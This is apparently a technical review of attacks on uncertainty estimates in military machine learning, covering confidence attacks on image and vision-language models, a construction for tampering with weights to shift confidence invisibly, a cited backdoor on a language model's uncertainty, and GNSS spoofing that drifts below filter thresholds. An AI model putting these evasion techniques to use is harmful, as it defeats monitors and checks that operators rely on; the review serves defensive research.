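*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers a network's confidence on images it classifies correctly and raises it on images it gets wrong, without changing any of its answers. Accuracy stays the same, so anyone watching for a drop in accuracy would miss the attack. In one example, a network mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank, with low confidence. After the attack, it was more confident in that mistake than in its correct classification of a real tank.

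The test of the attack used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The measure of damage was the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. The table gives this average for an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

| Network and uncertainty method | No attack | Changes up to 0.13 grey levels | Changes up to 1.3 grey levels |
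|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 7% | 27% | 56% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 6% | 15% | 52% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet50s | 6% | 13% | 51% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9% | 38% | 62% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 9% | 34% | 62% |

ResNet50 is wrong on 24% of these pictures, so accepting its answers in random order would give an average error rate of 24%. The worst possible order, with every wrong answer first, would give an average of about e(1 + ln(1/e)) for an overall error rate e, or 58% here. The average under attack was 56%, so the attack had almost completely reversed the ranking. Another network, EfficientNet, is right on 78% of the pictures, but under attack, a user who accepted only its most confident 20% of answers would have received almost nothing but errors.

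SelectiveNet, which learns during training which inputs to reject, did no better. In two versions trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate among accepted answers rose under attack from 0.12% to 7.96% and from 0.67% to 8.29%. Those are almost the highest rates possible at that coverage, so nearly every mistake was among the accepted answers. The error rates would have been lower, at about 5% and 6%, if the networks had accepted every input.

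The attacker often did the most damage by targeting the ordinary softmax confidence, even when the system used dropout or SelectiveNet's own rejection score. Keeping the uncertainty method secret therefore offers little protection, though hiding the network helps more. An attacker who could only query EfficientNet for labels, and had to compute the changes on ten substitute networks, had to change pixels by up to 13 grey levels to raise the average error from 7% to 30%.

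The experiment favours the attacker in two ways. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the picture would erase most changes of 0.13 of a level. The attacker also needs to know which of the model's answers are right, or to have another model that can guess well. This is less of an obstacle in war than in most settings, because an enemy who sets out decoys knows which vehicles are real.

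### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Ledda and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that overconfidence attacks can manipulate methods that compare several draws, even though the attacker has to make all the draws agree. (They defined underconfidence attacks but did not test them.) With changes of up to eight grey levels, the variance between the members of a five-network ensemble fell to around one millionth, and for networks trained with dropout it fell to around one ten-thousandth. Accuracy did not suffer in either case.

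Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 familiar images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a related set whose categories the networks had not learned. Before the attack, the networks rejected mostly the unfamiliar images, as they should. As the attacker altered those images more strongly, the networks began to reject familiar ones first. The researchers conclude that, of the methods they tested, ensembles were the least robust and dropout the most.

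That seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv, who found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient than small ones. But they never compared ensembles with dropout on the same network design, so both findings may be right. In their results, an ensemble of ten halves the damaged error rate when the changes are tiny, but hardly reduces it when they reach 1.3 grey levels. One possible reason for the weakness of ensembles is that their members stay fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the exact networks that will process the image, whereas dropout makes new random draws each time.

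In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tested attacks that raise or lower a Bayesian model's uncertainty. They trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and used letters as unfamiliar inputs. Without an attack, the network's predictions had higher entropy for letters than for digits. The attacks raised the entropy for digits and lowered it for letters. Raising it was easier, but with the largest changes tested, either attack alone nearly erased the difference. They also simulated selective prediction on an equal mix of digits and letters, keeping the images whose predictions had the lowest entropy. Under attack, accuracy fell sharply at every level of coverage.

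Their experiments with regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, help show when an underconfidence attack can work. They fitted a Bayesian linear model with two inputs and constant noise. With 1,000 training examples, almost all the uncertainty was aleatoric, which no change to the inputs could alter. With only ten examples, the attacker could raise the epistemic part by moving an input away from the training data. When the two inputs were strongly correlated, however, the attack worked even with 1,000 examples, presumably because some combinations of inputs were still missing from the data. Training data from a military sensor whose readings usually rise and fall together could have similar gaps.

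How much the attacker had to know varied from test to test. In the linear model, an attacker with different training data and prior assumptions failed to raise the uncertainty, however large the changes. Against a small Bayesian network that predicted wine quality from chemical measurements, attackers who didn't know the network's design did about as well as those who did. Those who knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements did much worse. Arce and colleagues regard secrecy as a partial defence, which seems fair given these mixed results.

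### Models that combine images and language

Some attacks reduce the model's estimated uncertainty even when the attacker only wants a wrong answer. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP, a widely used model that labels a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. Uncertainty was often lower on attacked images than on the clean originals, in some cases after changes of a single grey level. Feng and colleagues had seen the same reversal in Bayesian networks. An alarm triggered by high uncertainty would be less likely to go off on such images than on normal ones.

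Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, repeated Galil and El-Yaniv's experiment, this time on larger models that answer questions about pictures in words. Their attacker could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, but the model's written answer had to stay the same, character for character. They saved each altered picture as an 8-bit image before checking the answer, so the changes had to survive rounding.

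The team tested four models on three sets of questions and measured confidence in seven ways. These included the probability of the words in the answer and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. They scored each method by its AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Before the attack, the median AUROC across the seven methods was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. An attacker who knew which answers were correct pushed the median to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations of model and question set, and 83 of the 84 individual results fell below 0.5, the score for guessing.

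An enemy may not know which answers are correct, so the team tried an attacker who assumed that confident answers were right and unconfident ones wrong. This attacker still drove the scores below 0.5, though less far, to between 0.26 and 0.46. The team tested this attack on only two of the seven confidence measures.

They also simulated a system that accepts an answer only above a fixed confidence threshold, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, an attack designed for a different confidence measure made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, they found that the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set in 8 of the 12 combinations, and in all 12 when the attacker targeted the confidence measure the system used.

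A separate model can check the answers instead, but this helped only when the attacker had no access to the checker. On average, the checker's AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images altered to mislead the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's score, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to its workings. This is an argument for military systems to run the checker on a different network from the main model and get it from a different supplier.

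The attack needs full access to the answering model and must be computed separately for each picture, and changes made for one model transfer poorly to others. Longer answers also gave some protection, as probes on two of the four models remained better than chance when the answers ran to dozens of words. The study did not test methods that put the same question to a model several times and compare its answers.

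### Altered weights

The attacks described so far change the input, but an attacker who can alter the stored model can change its confidence without changing the inputs. Rabanser warns that an attacker can manipulate uncertainty signals while accuracy stays high. That warning also applies here, and a short proof shows that such manipulation is possible for ordinary networks.

In a network of ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and otherwise pass it through unchanged, two layers can compute a function b(x) that equals 1 inside a chosen region of inputs and falls to 0 across a narrow border. If the original network always answers "tank" in that region, adding c · b(x) to its raw score for "tank" changes its confidence there. A positive c raises the confidence and a negative c lowers it. The label stays the same as long as a negative c is smaller in size than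 the raw-score lead of "tank" over the next class. Beyond the border, b(x) is 0, so the outputs don't change.

For example, if the raw scores are 3 for tank and 1 for truck, the softmax function gives tank 88%. Setting c to 5 raises this to 99.9%, and setting it to −1.9 lowers it to about 52%, but the answer is still "tank" in both cases. If the region contains decoys that the network already mistakes for tanks, raising the confidence makes those mistakes look certain. If it contains a particular type of real tank, lowering the confidence makes the system send all of them to an analyst or discard them.

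The proof shows that such a network exists if the model has room for the extra units. It doesn't show how well someone could hide them from an engineer who inspects the file. Accuracy tests would not find the change, even with inputs from inside the region, because the labels stay the same. A calibration test could find it if the test included enough of those inputs. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file would reveal tampering after delivery, but not earlier tampering by the supplier. An attacker can also act during training. Zeng and colleagues, as cited by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, used a backdoor to manipulate a language model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions.

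### Adversarial training

The standard defence against attacks on a model's answers is adversarial training. At each step, the training program looks for the small change to each image that does the most harm, then adjusts the weights to reduce that harm. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) examined whether this also protects the uncertainty estimate. They measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce by changing an image within a set limit. A narrow span limits both overconfidence and underconfidence attacks.

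The theory assumes two classes and unlimited training data, which removes epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so an attacker who wants to maximize entropy must change the image as much as one who wants to flip the label. A network that resists label flips therefore also limits underconfidence attacks.

The argument about overconfidence attacks is less direct. Let z be the true probability of a class for some input, and β the amount by which an attacker can shift the model's predicted probability. Ordinary training leads the model to predict z. Adversarial training has to allow for an attack that lowers the probability of whichever class is correct, so it minimises

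−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

where α is the model's prediction on the clean input. The minimum is at α = z − β(2z − 1), which lies closer to 50% than z does. If z is 90% and β is 0.1, for instance, the model predicts 82%, and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker then has further to go to reach any given low entropy.

That is true for a fixed alarm threshold, but engineers normally set the threshold using the network's own clean images. If the entropy of those images rises, the threshold rises too, and some of the benefit disappears. The narrower span is more valuable than the higher starting point.

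The team measured the span on 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight grey levels, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network. If these are natural-log entropies, whose maximum for ten classes is 2.3, the attacker could still move the uncertainty by about 15% to 40% of the full scale. The excluded network had the smallest span, 0.15, but the researchers marked it as unreliable because its design can make this type of attack fail without making the network any safer.

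Ledda and colleagues also used an overconfidence attack to disguise unfamiliar images, taken from CIFAR-100 categories that the networks had not learned. In five of the six networks tested, the AUROC for recognising these images by their entropy fell from about 0.82 to about 0.65. In the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance. Adversarial training thus usually preserved some ability to recognise unfamiliar images. The study's tables don't include networks without adversarial training, and the researchers rely on their 2023 results for that comparison. They measured only entropy, so the findings don't apply to mutual information, the score used in the radar study.

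Galil and El-Yaniv had earlier concluded that adversarial training gave no significant protection, but they tested only one network, taken from work that used attacked images mainly to improve ordinary recognition. With changes of up to 0.13 grey levels, that network did have a lower average error among its accepted answers, at 14% compared with 29% for the ordinary version. The benefit vanished at 1.3 grey levels, with errors of 57% and 55%. The protection from adversarial training seems to depend on the kind of training and on whether the enemy's changes stay within the size the engineers expected.

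### Training the uncertainty directly

Lu and colleagues trained CLIP to keep both its answers and its uncertainty stable under attack. Their method penalises differences between the model's outputs on attacked and clean versions of each image, both in the relative support for each class and in the overall strength of the evidence. Averaged over 16 image datasets, accuracy under a strong attack of one grey level rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 64% to 54%. Under attacks of two grey levels, the retrained model was better calibrated than the other defences they compared, and its uncertainty was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

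The method did badly on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. Accuracy on clean images fell from 43% to 19%, and accuracy under the strong attack was 2%, compared with 11% for an older defence. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how much these images differ from the photographs CLIP was originally trained on. Radar images differ even more, so the method may not suit them. The tests also used only attacks aimed at the model's answers. They show that training can correct the false certainty these attacks cause as a side effect, but not what would happen if an attacker targeted the uncertainty estimate.

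Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran that test on a narrower defence. They left the vision-language models unchanged and used adversarial training only on the probes that read confidence from the models' internal activity. Probes that resisted the attack better were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On one model, the most accurate probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on clean images and 0.06 under attack. More robust training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.39, still below chance, but lowered it to 0.63 on clean images. None of the probes met the standard the team had set in advance, which included an AUROC above 0.55 under attack. The team did not try retraining the whole model, which might work better because a probe can't change the internal activity it reads.

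### Limits on attacking a radar or radio signal

All of these experiments gave the attacker exact control of the model's inputs or weights, which an enemy outside the system would rarely have. In the radar study, an attacker inside the system could have adjusted 7,744 pixels separately, while an enemy who fixes three scatterers to a vehicle can adjust only 21 numbers. An enemy using a radio transmitter also lacks exact control, because delays, reflections and fading that the enemy can only estimate will distort even a carefully computed waveform before it reaches the receiver.

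Heavy JPEG compression of the altered images weakens attacks on confidence but does not stop them. In tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, it reduced the range over which the attacker could move the model's confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. An attacker who accounted for the compression might recover some of the lost range.

These limits probably protect much better against overconfidence attacks than against underconfidence attacks. An enemy who wants a wrong answer to look certain has to move the input into a particular part of the model's input space, and distortion on the way may make it miss. Raising the model's uncertainty may only require degrading the signal, which an ordinary jammer already does without any knowledge of the model. The limits also do not help against an enemy who is already inside the data link or has altered the weights. Testing whether scatterers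 can both fool a radar classifier and keep its uncertainty low would require an attacker who aims at both.

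## Radio signals: an ensemble that classifies modulation under interference

A radio receiver picks up any transmission on its frequency, so an enemy can alter a signal classifier's input without touching the target or breaking into a network. Many classifiers identify a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry information. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two phases, QPSK uses four and 8PSK uses eight. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies the wave's strength as well as its phase, with 16 combinations in QAM16 and 64 in QAM64.

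The receiver stores the wave as pairs of numbers, called I/Q samples, that describe its strength and phase at each moment. The classifier identifies the modulation from a short stretch, often 128 samples, without prior knowledge of the transmitter. In *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe how armed forces use the result to infer a radar's intentions and to help identify the particular emitter. They warn that a classifier limited to known types may label a new threat as a familiar one, and that the defender's countermeasures may then be poorly suited to the enemy's system.

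### Noise and ambiguity

Engineers state the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has one tenth.

Noise scatters the received phases around the transmitted ones. The phases of QPSK are 90° apart and those of 8PSK only 45°, so with enough scatter the two can produce practically the same 128 samples. More training data can't help the classifier tell such signals apart, so low SNR is the main source of aleatoric uncertainty in this task. *PRISM-AMC* (Akram, Graham and Vikalo, 2026) names interference, hardware impairments and similarities between the modulation types as further sources.

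Accuracy is much lower at low signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs). Senthilvelan and Abeykoon (2026), in *Bit-Accurate FPGA Evaluation of Learned Feature Gating*, ran a very small classifier for 11 modulation types on a reprogrammable chip. One version was right 20% of the time at SNRs between −20 and −2 dB, 71% between 0 and 8 dB, and 76.5% between 10 and 18 dB. At the lowest SNRs, it did little better than the 9% expected from guessing.

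Noise doesn't explain every error. Even on the strong signals, the networks recognised only about 19% of QAM64 examples, possibly because the 32 summary features they use leave out too much detail. A more detailed input could make QAM64 easier to recognise.

### Fifteen networks

Yang and Sahay (2025), in *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification*, trained a deep ensemble of 15 convolutional networks to classify modulation. To their knowledge, nobody had used an ensemble to quantify uncertainty in this task. The networks have the same design and training set, and the ensemble averages their probabilities to choose a label.

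Yang and Sahay used two public datasets. RadioML 2016.10a contains simulated signals of 11 modulation types. RadioML 2018.01a has 24 types, and they describe it as recorded over the air. They give the SNR range of RadioML 2016.10a as −10 to 20 dB, but *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) gives it as −20 to 18 dB, so it is unclear whether the test included signals below −10 dB.

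The study compares the ensemble with a single network of the same kind and with a Bayesian neural network. Besides accuracy and the Brier score, it reports the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct type, averaged over all signals. A model that gives the correct type a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one that gives it 1% scores 4.6, so this measure penalizes confident errors heavily.

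On both datasets the ensemble had the best accuracy, Brier score and log-likelihood. The single network came close in accuracy, while the Bayesian network's accuracy dropped sharply on the 24 modulation types. Because the Brier score and log-likelihood also penalise wrong labels, that drop makes the Bayesian comparison hard to interpret. The single network is the stronger competitor, but the study didn't test it with rescaled confidence, which might have done better with little extra computation.

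### What the intervals measure

To express uncertainty about one signal, Yang and Sahay compute a confidence interval for the probability of each modulation type:

ŷ ± z √(S² / B)

Here ŷ is the networks' average probability, S² is the variance of their probabilities, B is the number of networks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 15 networks, the standard error is 0.2/√15, or about 0.05, and the interval is ŷ ± 0.10. With 60 networks that disagreed just as much, the interval would be ŷ ± 0.05.

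The interval therefore shows how precisely the 15 networks estimate the mean prediction of all the networks that the same training might have produced. An operator who wants to know how much the networks disagree needs S. If seven networks give a modulation type a probability of 100% and eight give it 0%, they disagree about as much as they can, but the interval runs only from about 20% to 70%.

The ensemble's intervals were wider than the Bayesian network's for both correct and wrong labels. When the Bayesian network was wrong at −10 dB, the width of its intervals was mostly close to zero, which Yang and Sahay call overconfidence. It also made the fewest predictions above 80%, which they call underconfidence. A network can be both, because its intervals have no width when every draw gives the same undecided probabilities. The number of draws also affects the width, and Yang and Sahay don't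 state how many the Bayesian network used.

The coverage measure has a similar problem. A signal counts as covered if the interval for its correct type contains 1. (A stricter version also requires the intervals for all other types to contain 0.) If all 15 networks give the correct type a probability of 0.95, the interval shrinks to that single point and the signal doesn't count. If 12 networks give it a probability of 1 and three give it 0, the average is only 0.8, but the interval just reaches 1, so the signal counts. A single network has no interval, so its coverage is automatically zero.

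Knowing whether wide intervals indicate wrong labels would be more useful. The graphs give some evidence that they do, since the ensemble's intervals narrow for correct labels as the SNR rises but stay wide for wrong ones. An AUROC or a risk–coverage curve would have measured how well interval width separates the two.

### Scaling an attack to the noise

Sadeghi and Larsson introduced the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which is the power of the attacker's added signal divided by the power of the noise. In decibels,

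PNR = PSR + SNR

where PSR is the ratio of the perturbation's power to the signal's. They regard a perturbation as almost imperceptible to the receiver if it is no stronger than the noise, meaning a PNR of 0 dB or less. At about that level, an attacker with full knowledge of a standard network could make it misclassify every signal. A simpler attack, which adds the same waveform to every signal, still did far more damage than random jamming of equal power.

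Yang and Sahay first tested a PNR of 5 dB at every SNR, which gives the perturbation about three times the noise's power. At an SNR of 18 dB, the perturbation has 5% of the signal's power, but at −10 dB it has 32 times the signal's power, which amounts to heavy jamming. They also held the SNR at 10 dB and varied the PNR. The ensemble lost less accuracy than the other methods as the attack grew stronger.

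They take this as evidence of better uncertainty quantification, but they report only accuracy for the attacked signals. Averaging 15 networks may keep more labels correct without raising the uncertainty on the wrong ones. To show that the ensemble could detect an attack, they would have to compare its uncertainty on clean and attacked signals at the same SNR, since weak signals raise uncertainty even without an attack.

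The attack itself was also mild. It takes a single step:

r′ = r + ε · sign(∇L(θ_b, r, y))

The attacker moves each number in the signal r by ε in the direction that would increase the loss L for the true type y. θ_b stands for the weights of one member of the ensemble. Yang and Sahay don't say which member they chose, or how they applied the attack to the other 14. If all 15 networks received the same altered signal, only one faced an attack designed for it, while the single network presumably faced an attack designed for itself. If each member received its own altered version, the test was harder on the ensemble, but such an attack is physically impossible because a receiver picks up one signal at a time.

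An ensemble's resistance to attack depends partly on how well an attack on one of its networks works against the others. In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, earlier work for the US Navy, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) used the same one-step attack at 5 dB on four modulation types. The attack cut the accuracy of a network that reads raw samples from 99% to 39%. A network of the same design that reads the signal's frequency spectrum still classified 89.5% of those attacked signals correctly. They therefore built an ensemble that mixes designs and inputs, and it withstood attacks computed on an outside network better than the defences they compared it with. The 15 networks in the ensemble this section describes share one design and one kind of input, so an attack on one of them probably carries over to the others more easily.

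Sadeghi and Larsson found that such differences gave much less protection. Their fixed waveform worked almost as well when they computed it on a substitute network with a quite different design, even without synchronising it to the target signal. A proper test of the 15-network ensemble would attack the averaged prediction over many steps, and then also try to suppress the disagreement between the networks, as the attacks on image ensembles did.

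The wireless channel distorts a perturbation on its way to the receiver, which helps the defender somewhat. According to *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), an attack that ignores this distortion has almost no effect at low PNR. Yang and Sahay added their perturbation directly to the received signal, which gave the attacker an advantage in this respect.

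### Withholding an answer or asking a slower network

Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, tested whether a classifier of radar pulses can use its uncertainty to decide when to abstain. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work. The classifier has two versions, one Bayesian and one evidential. The evidential version compares each pulse with learned examples of every type and assigns any missing support to "don't know".

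The uncertainty thresholds were set so that the classifiers answered 80% of all pulses and abstained on the rest. On one simulated dataset, abstaining improved the evidential version's results by up to 46% at the lowest SNRs and the Bayesian version's by 5% to 10%. On a second dataset, the gains were up to 17% and 15%, respectively. Each dataset had one threshold for all noise levels, so the classifiers may have rejected far more than 20% of the noisiest pulses, and the 46% gain may be based on few answers. For the Bayesian version, aleatoric or total uncertainty worked slightly better than epistemic uncertainty, as one would expect when noise causes most of the errors.

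A system can pass a doubtful signal to a more accurate classifier instead of abstaining. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (Safak, Yerdeyatar and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a design. It converts each signal into a small spectrogram, a picture of the signal's power over time and frequency, which a fast network labels in 0.138 ms. A second network then processes the picture 30 times with dropout switched on, which takes 0.7 ms. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation, across those 30 runs, of the probability for whichever modulation type varies most. If the score exceeds a threshold, a third network processes the raw samples in sequence, which takes 15.2 ms. On 14 modulation types at 20 dB, the first network was 85.0% accurate and the third was 99.3% accurate.

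The design sets the threshold at 0.15, but the test of the whole system used 0.05. On 29,400 simulated signals, the score predicted the fast network's errors with an AUROC of 0.78. The system sent 38% of the signals to the slow network and labelled 92.6% of all signals correctly.

Using the slow network on any 38% of signals would have given some of that accuracy. If the fast network is right 83.3% of the time, its average in the main experiments, and the slow one 99.3%, choosing the signals at random would give about 89%. Choosing them by the score seems to add a few points. Safak and colleagues don't report the random baseline or the slow network's accuracy on its own on the same signals.

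An enemy could also exploit the routing by raising the uncertainty of every signal, which would increase the average processing time from 6.6 ms to 16 ms per signal. Each simulated signal lasts 20.5 ms, so a receiver that could normally keep up with three continuous channels could then keep up with only one. Safak and colleagues did not test this or any other attack. The design also rejects signals as unfamiliar when their score is far above the threshold, but they leave full validation of that step to future work.

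### Signals of an unknown type

Forces at war can expect to meet modulations that no training set contains, and uncertainty from dropout is an unreliable way to recognise them. Akram and colleagues trained a network 11 times, leaving out a different modulation each time, and used mutual information over 50 dropout passes to try to detect the missing one. The average AUROC was 0.696. It was 0.971 for BPSK, but between 0.484 and 0.540 for five of the 11 modulations, which is close to guessing. The network trained without QAM16 had an average uncertainty of 0.030 on QAM16 signals, lower than its 0.094 on wideband FM, which it had trained on.

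Zhang, Zhu and colleagues detect unknown signal types differently. They train a network to reconstruct the spectrograms of known types, and their system rejects any signal whose spectrogram the network reconstructs poorly. The system removes noise first, because otherwise weak signals of known types could look unknown.

The newest method, OSCAL, adapts a language model to read radio samples (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*). During training, the model receives each known signal twice, each time with a different half of the known types listed as possible answers. The model must name the signal's type if it is listed and answer "unknown" otherwise. The paper compares OSCAL with 18 other methods on signals between 0 and 20 dB. The table shows how many unknown signals the methods accepted as known when the threshold was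 set to accept 95% of known ones.

| Types left out of training | OSCAL | Best of the 18 others |
|---|---|---|
| QAM16, QAM64 | 55.5% | 47.7% |
| The same and 8PSK | 70.9% | 89.5% |
| The same, 8PSK and QPSK | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| The same, 8PSK, QPSK and AM-DSB | 90.0% | 30.8% |

OSCAL had the best average over the four tests on a combined measure of classification and rejection. But at this threshold it accepted at least two in five unknown signals, and no other method did well in all four tests. One reason appears in the second row, where QPSK was known and 8PSK was not. OSCAL matched 98.8% of the 8PSK signals to QPSK, and its scores separated them from known signals no better than chance. When the team also removed QPSK from training, the AUROC for 8PSK rose to 0.90. An enemy can exploit this by choosing a new modulation that closely resembles a common one.

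### What a small platform can carry

*UfM* (2026) measured the time, energy and memory that ensembles use to estimate distance from camera images on an Nvidia Orin AGX, a computer built for robots and vehicles. With ten networks, estimating the uncertainty accounted for about 90% of each. Smaller devices may not have enough memory for an ensemble. In *TCUQ* (2025), an ensemble for classifying small photographs did not fit on the smaller of two microcontrollers, although an ensemble for classifying spoken commands did.

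Radio classifiers can be much smaller than image networks. Senthilvelan and Abeykoon built one that stores its parameters in under 12 kilobytes and takes about 0.48 ms per signal at 50 MHz. Fifteen of them would need about 173 kilobytes and take at most 7.3 ms if run one after another. That would suit a small drone, but each network is right only 47% of the time across all SNRs, and nobody has shown that an ensemble of such weak networks gives useful uncertainty estimates.

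More capable classifiers need more power. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (2026) lists reprogrammable-chip designs for modulation recognition that draw between 0.85 and 10.5 watts. Running 15 networks one after another on one of these chips would leave the power roughly unchanged but multiply the time and energy per signal by 15. OSCAL needs only one model instead of an ensemble, but that model has 607 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 1.2 gigabytes, roughly 100,000 times as much memory as the small classifier.

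## Satellite navigation: recognising jamming and spoofing

The small drone that might carry a radio classifier also needs its position, which it usually gets from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Galileo. A receiver computes its position, called a fix, from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals arrive weaker than the receiver's own noise, and the receiver can find them only because it has each satellite's code in advance. Because the signals are so weak, a nearby transmitter needs very little power to interfere with them.

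Jamming drowns out the genuine signals, while spoofing imitates them so that the receiver computes a false position or time. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill et al., 2025) describes meaconing, a simple kind of spoofing that retransmits genuine signals after a delay. According to *Self-supervised federated GNSS spoofing detection with opportunistic data* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025), civilian signals usually carry no proof of origin, and even if they did, an attacker could still relay genuine ones.

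Strong jamming removes the position fix altogether, which the navigation system detects at once. Weaker jamming is harder to detect. *JaGNet* (Kesić, Blatnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that cheap receivers under moderate jamming keep reporting a valid fix that is wrong by up to several metres. In both cases the jammer adds noise, which should lead the receiver to raise its estimate of its own error. But a spoofer's counterfeit signals can be strong and clean, so the receiver may report a smaller error than usual for a position that is kilometres off. To detect spoofing, the system needs another source of information about its expected position.

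### Testing each fix against a prediction

Most navigation systems use a Kalman filter to predict where the next satellite fix should fall. The filter starts from its last estimate of position and speed and projects it forward using accelerometers and gyroscopes, together called an inertial measurement unit. When the fix arrives, the filter subtracts the prediction from it to get a difference called the innovation.

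Whether an innovation is suspicious depends on how uncertain the prediction and the fix are. The filter keeps a variance for each, and the sum of the two is the variance it expects the innovation to have. For two independent coordinates, east and north, the test score is

d² = e² / Sₑ + n² / Sₙ

where e and n are the innovations in metres and Sₑ and Sₙ their expected variances. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nobody is interfering, the score exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2). A false alarm rate of 1% therefore requires a threshold of −2 ln 0.01, or 9.21.

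Suppose a spoofer moves the fix 20 metres east of the prediction without changing the north coordinate. If the innovation has a standard deviation of 5 metres, the score is (20/5)² = 16 and the filter rejects the fix. If noise raises the standard deviation to 10 metres, the score falls to 4 and the filter accepts the fix. The largest eastward offset that can pass doubles from 15 metres to 30. Wider uncertainty can therefore let a false signal through, even when the uncertainty estimate is correct.

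If the filter's standard deviation stays at 5 metres during jamming but the true value has doubled, the filter rejects about 32% of genuine fixes instead of 1%. Even a 1% rate produces 36 false alarms an hour in a receiver that produces a fix every second. Cutting that to one an hour requires a threshold of 16.4, which would let the 20-metre offset pass at either noise level. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) points out that a fix that passes the test shows only that there is too little evidence of an attack.

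### Drifting slowly under the threshold

A spoofer who expects such a test can move the false position a little at a time, keeping each innovation below the threshold. The filter then accepts each fix and shifts its estimate towards it, so the next prediction starts from the shifted position. The spoofer needs no access to the filter, only a reasonable guess at its expected variance and the vehicle's true position. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) reports simulations in which spoofing designed to get past innovation tests cut a drone's mission success from about 98% to between 28% and 29%.

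The usual remedy is to add up evidence over time. Nine fixes that each score 4 would all pass individually, but their total of 36 exceeds 34.8, the 99% threshold for a sum of nine scores. *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* (2019) uses a cumulative version of the test for this reason. However, the total will be lower if the filter has already begun to follow the spoofer, because the innovations then shrink.

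Adding up evidence also takes time. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method that needed 15 seconds to detect a false position drifting at 5 metres per second, by which time the position was 75 metres off. Another method, which used cheap inertial sensors on road vehicles, took three minutes. Both methods compared positions, but the paper proposes comparing the phase of the satellites' radio waves, which is much more sensitive.

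### Choosing training examples by their uncertainty

The innovation test can raise an alarm, but it doesn't identify the cause, and different causes need different remedies. A notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies, can remove a steady tone but not a fast sweep across the whole band. Learned classifiers are designed to identify the type of jammer from the raw signal, ideally before the receiver loses its fix. Their main difficulty is a shortage of examples, since jamming satellite navigation is illegal and new jammers keep appearing.

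In *Few-Shot Learning with Uncertainty-based Quadruplet Selection for Interference Classification in GNSS Data*, Ott, Heublein and colleagues (2024) used uncertainty to learn more from their few examples. The team, from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, mounted a receiver on a bridge over a motorway, where some passing vehicles carry jammers. The receiver recorded 20-millisecond snapshots, which experts labelled by hand. Of these, 197,574 had no interference and 253 did. The team sorted the 253 into eight classes, including pulses, tones, noise and chirps (tones that sweep across frequencies). The smallest class had nine examples.

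Their classifier turns each snapshot into a spectrogram and then into 512 numbers, the coordinates of a point. To add a new type of jammer, the user supplies a few labelled examples and the system averages their points. It assigns each later snapshot to the class with the nearest average. This works well only if training has put snapshots of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart.

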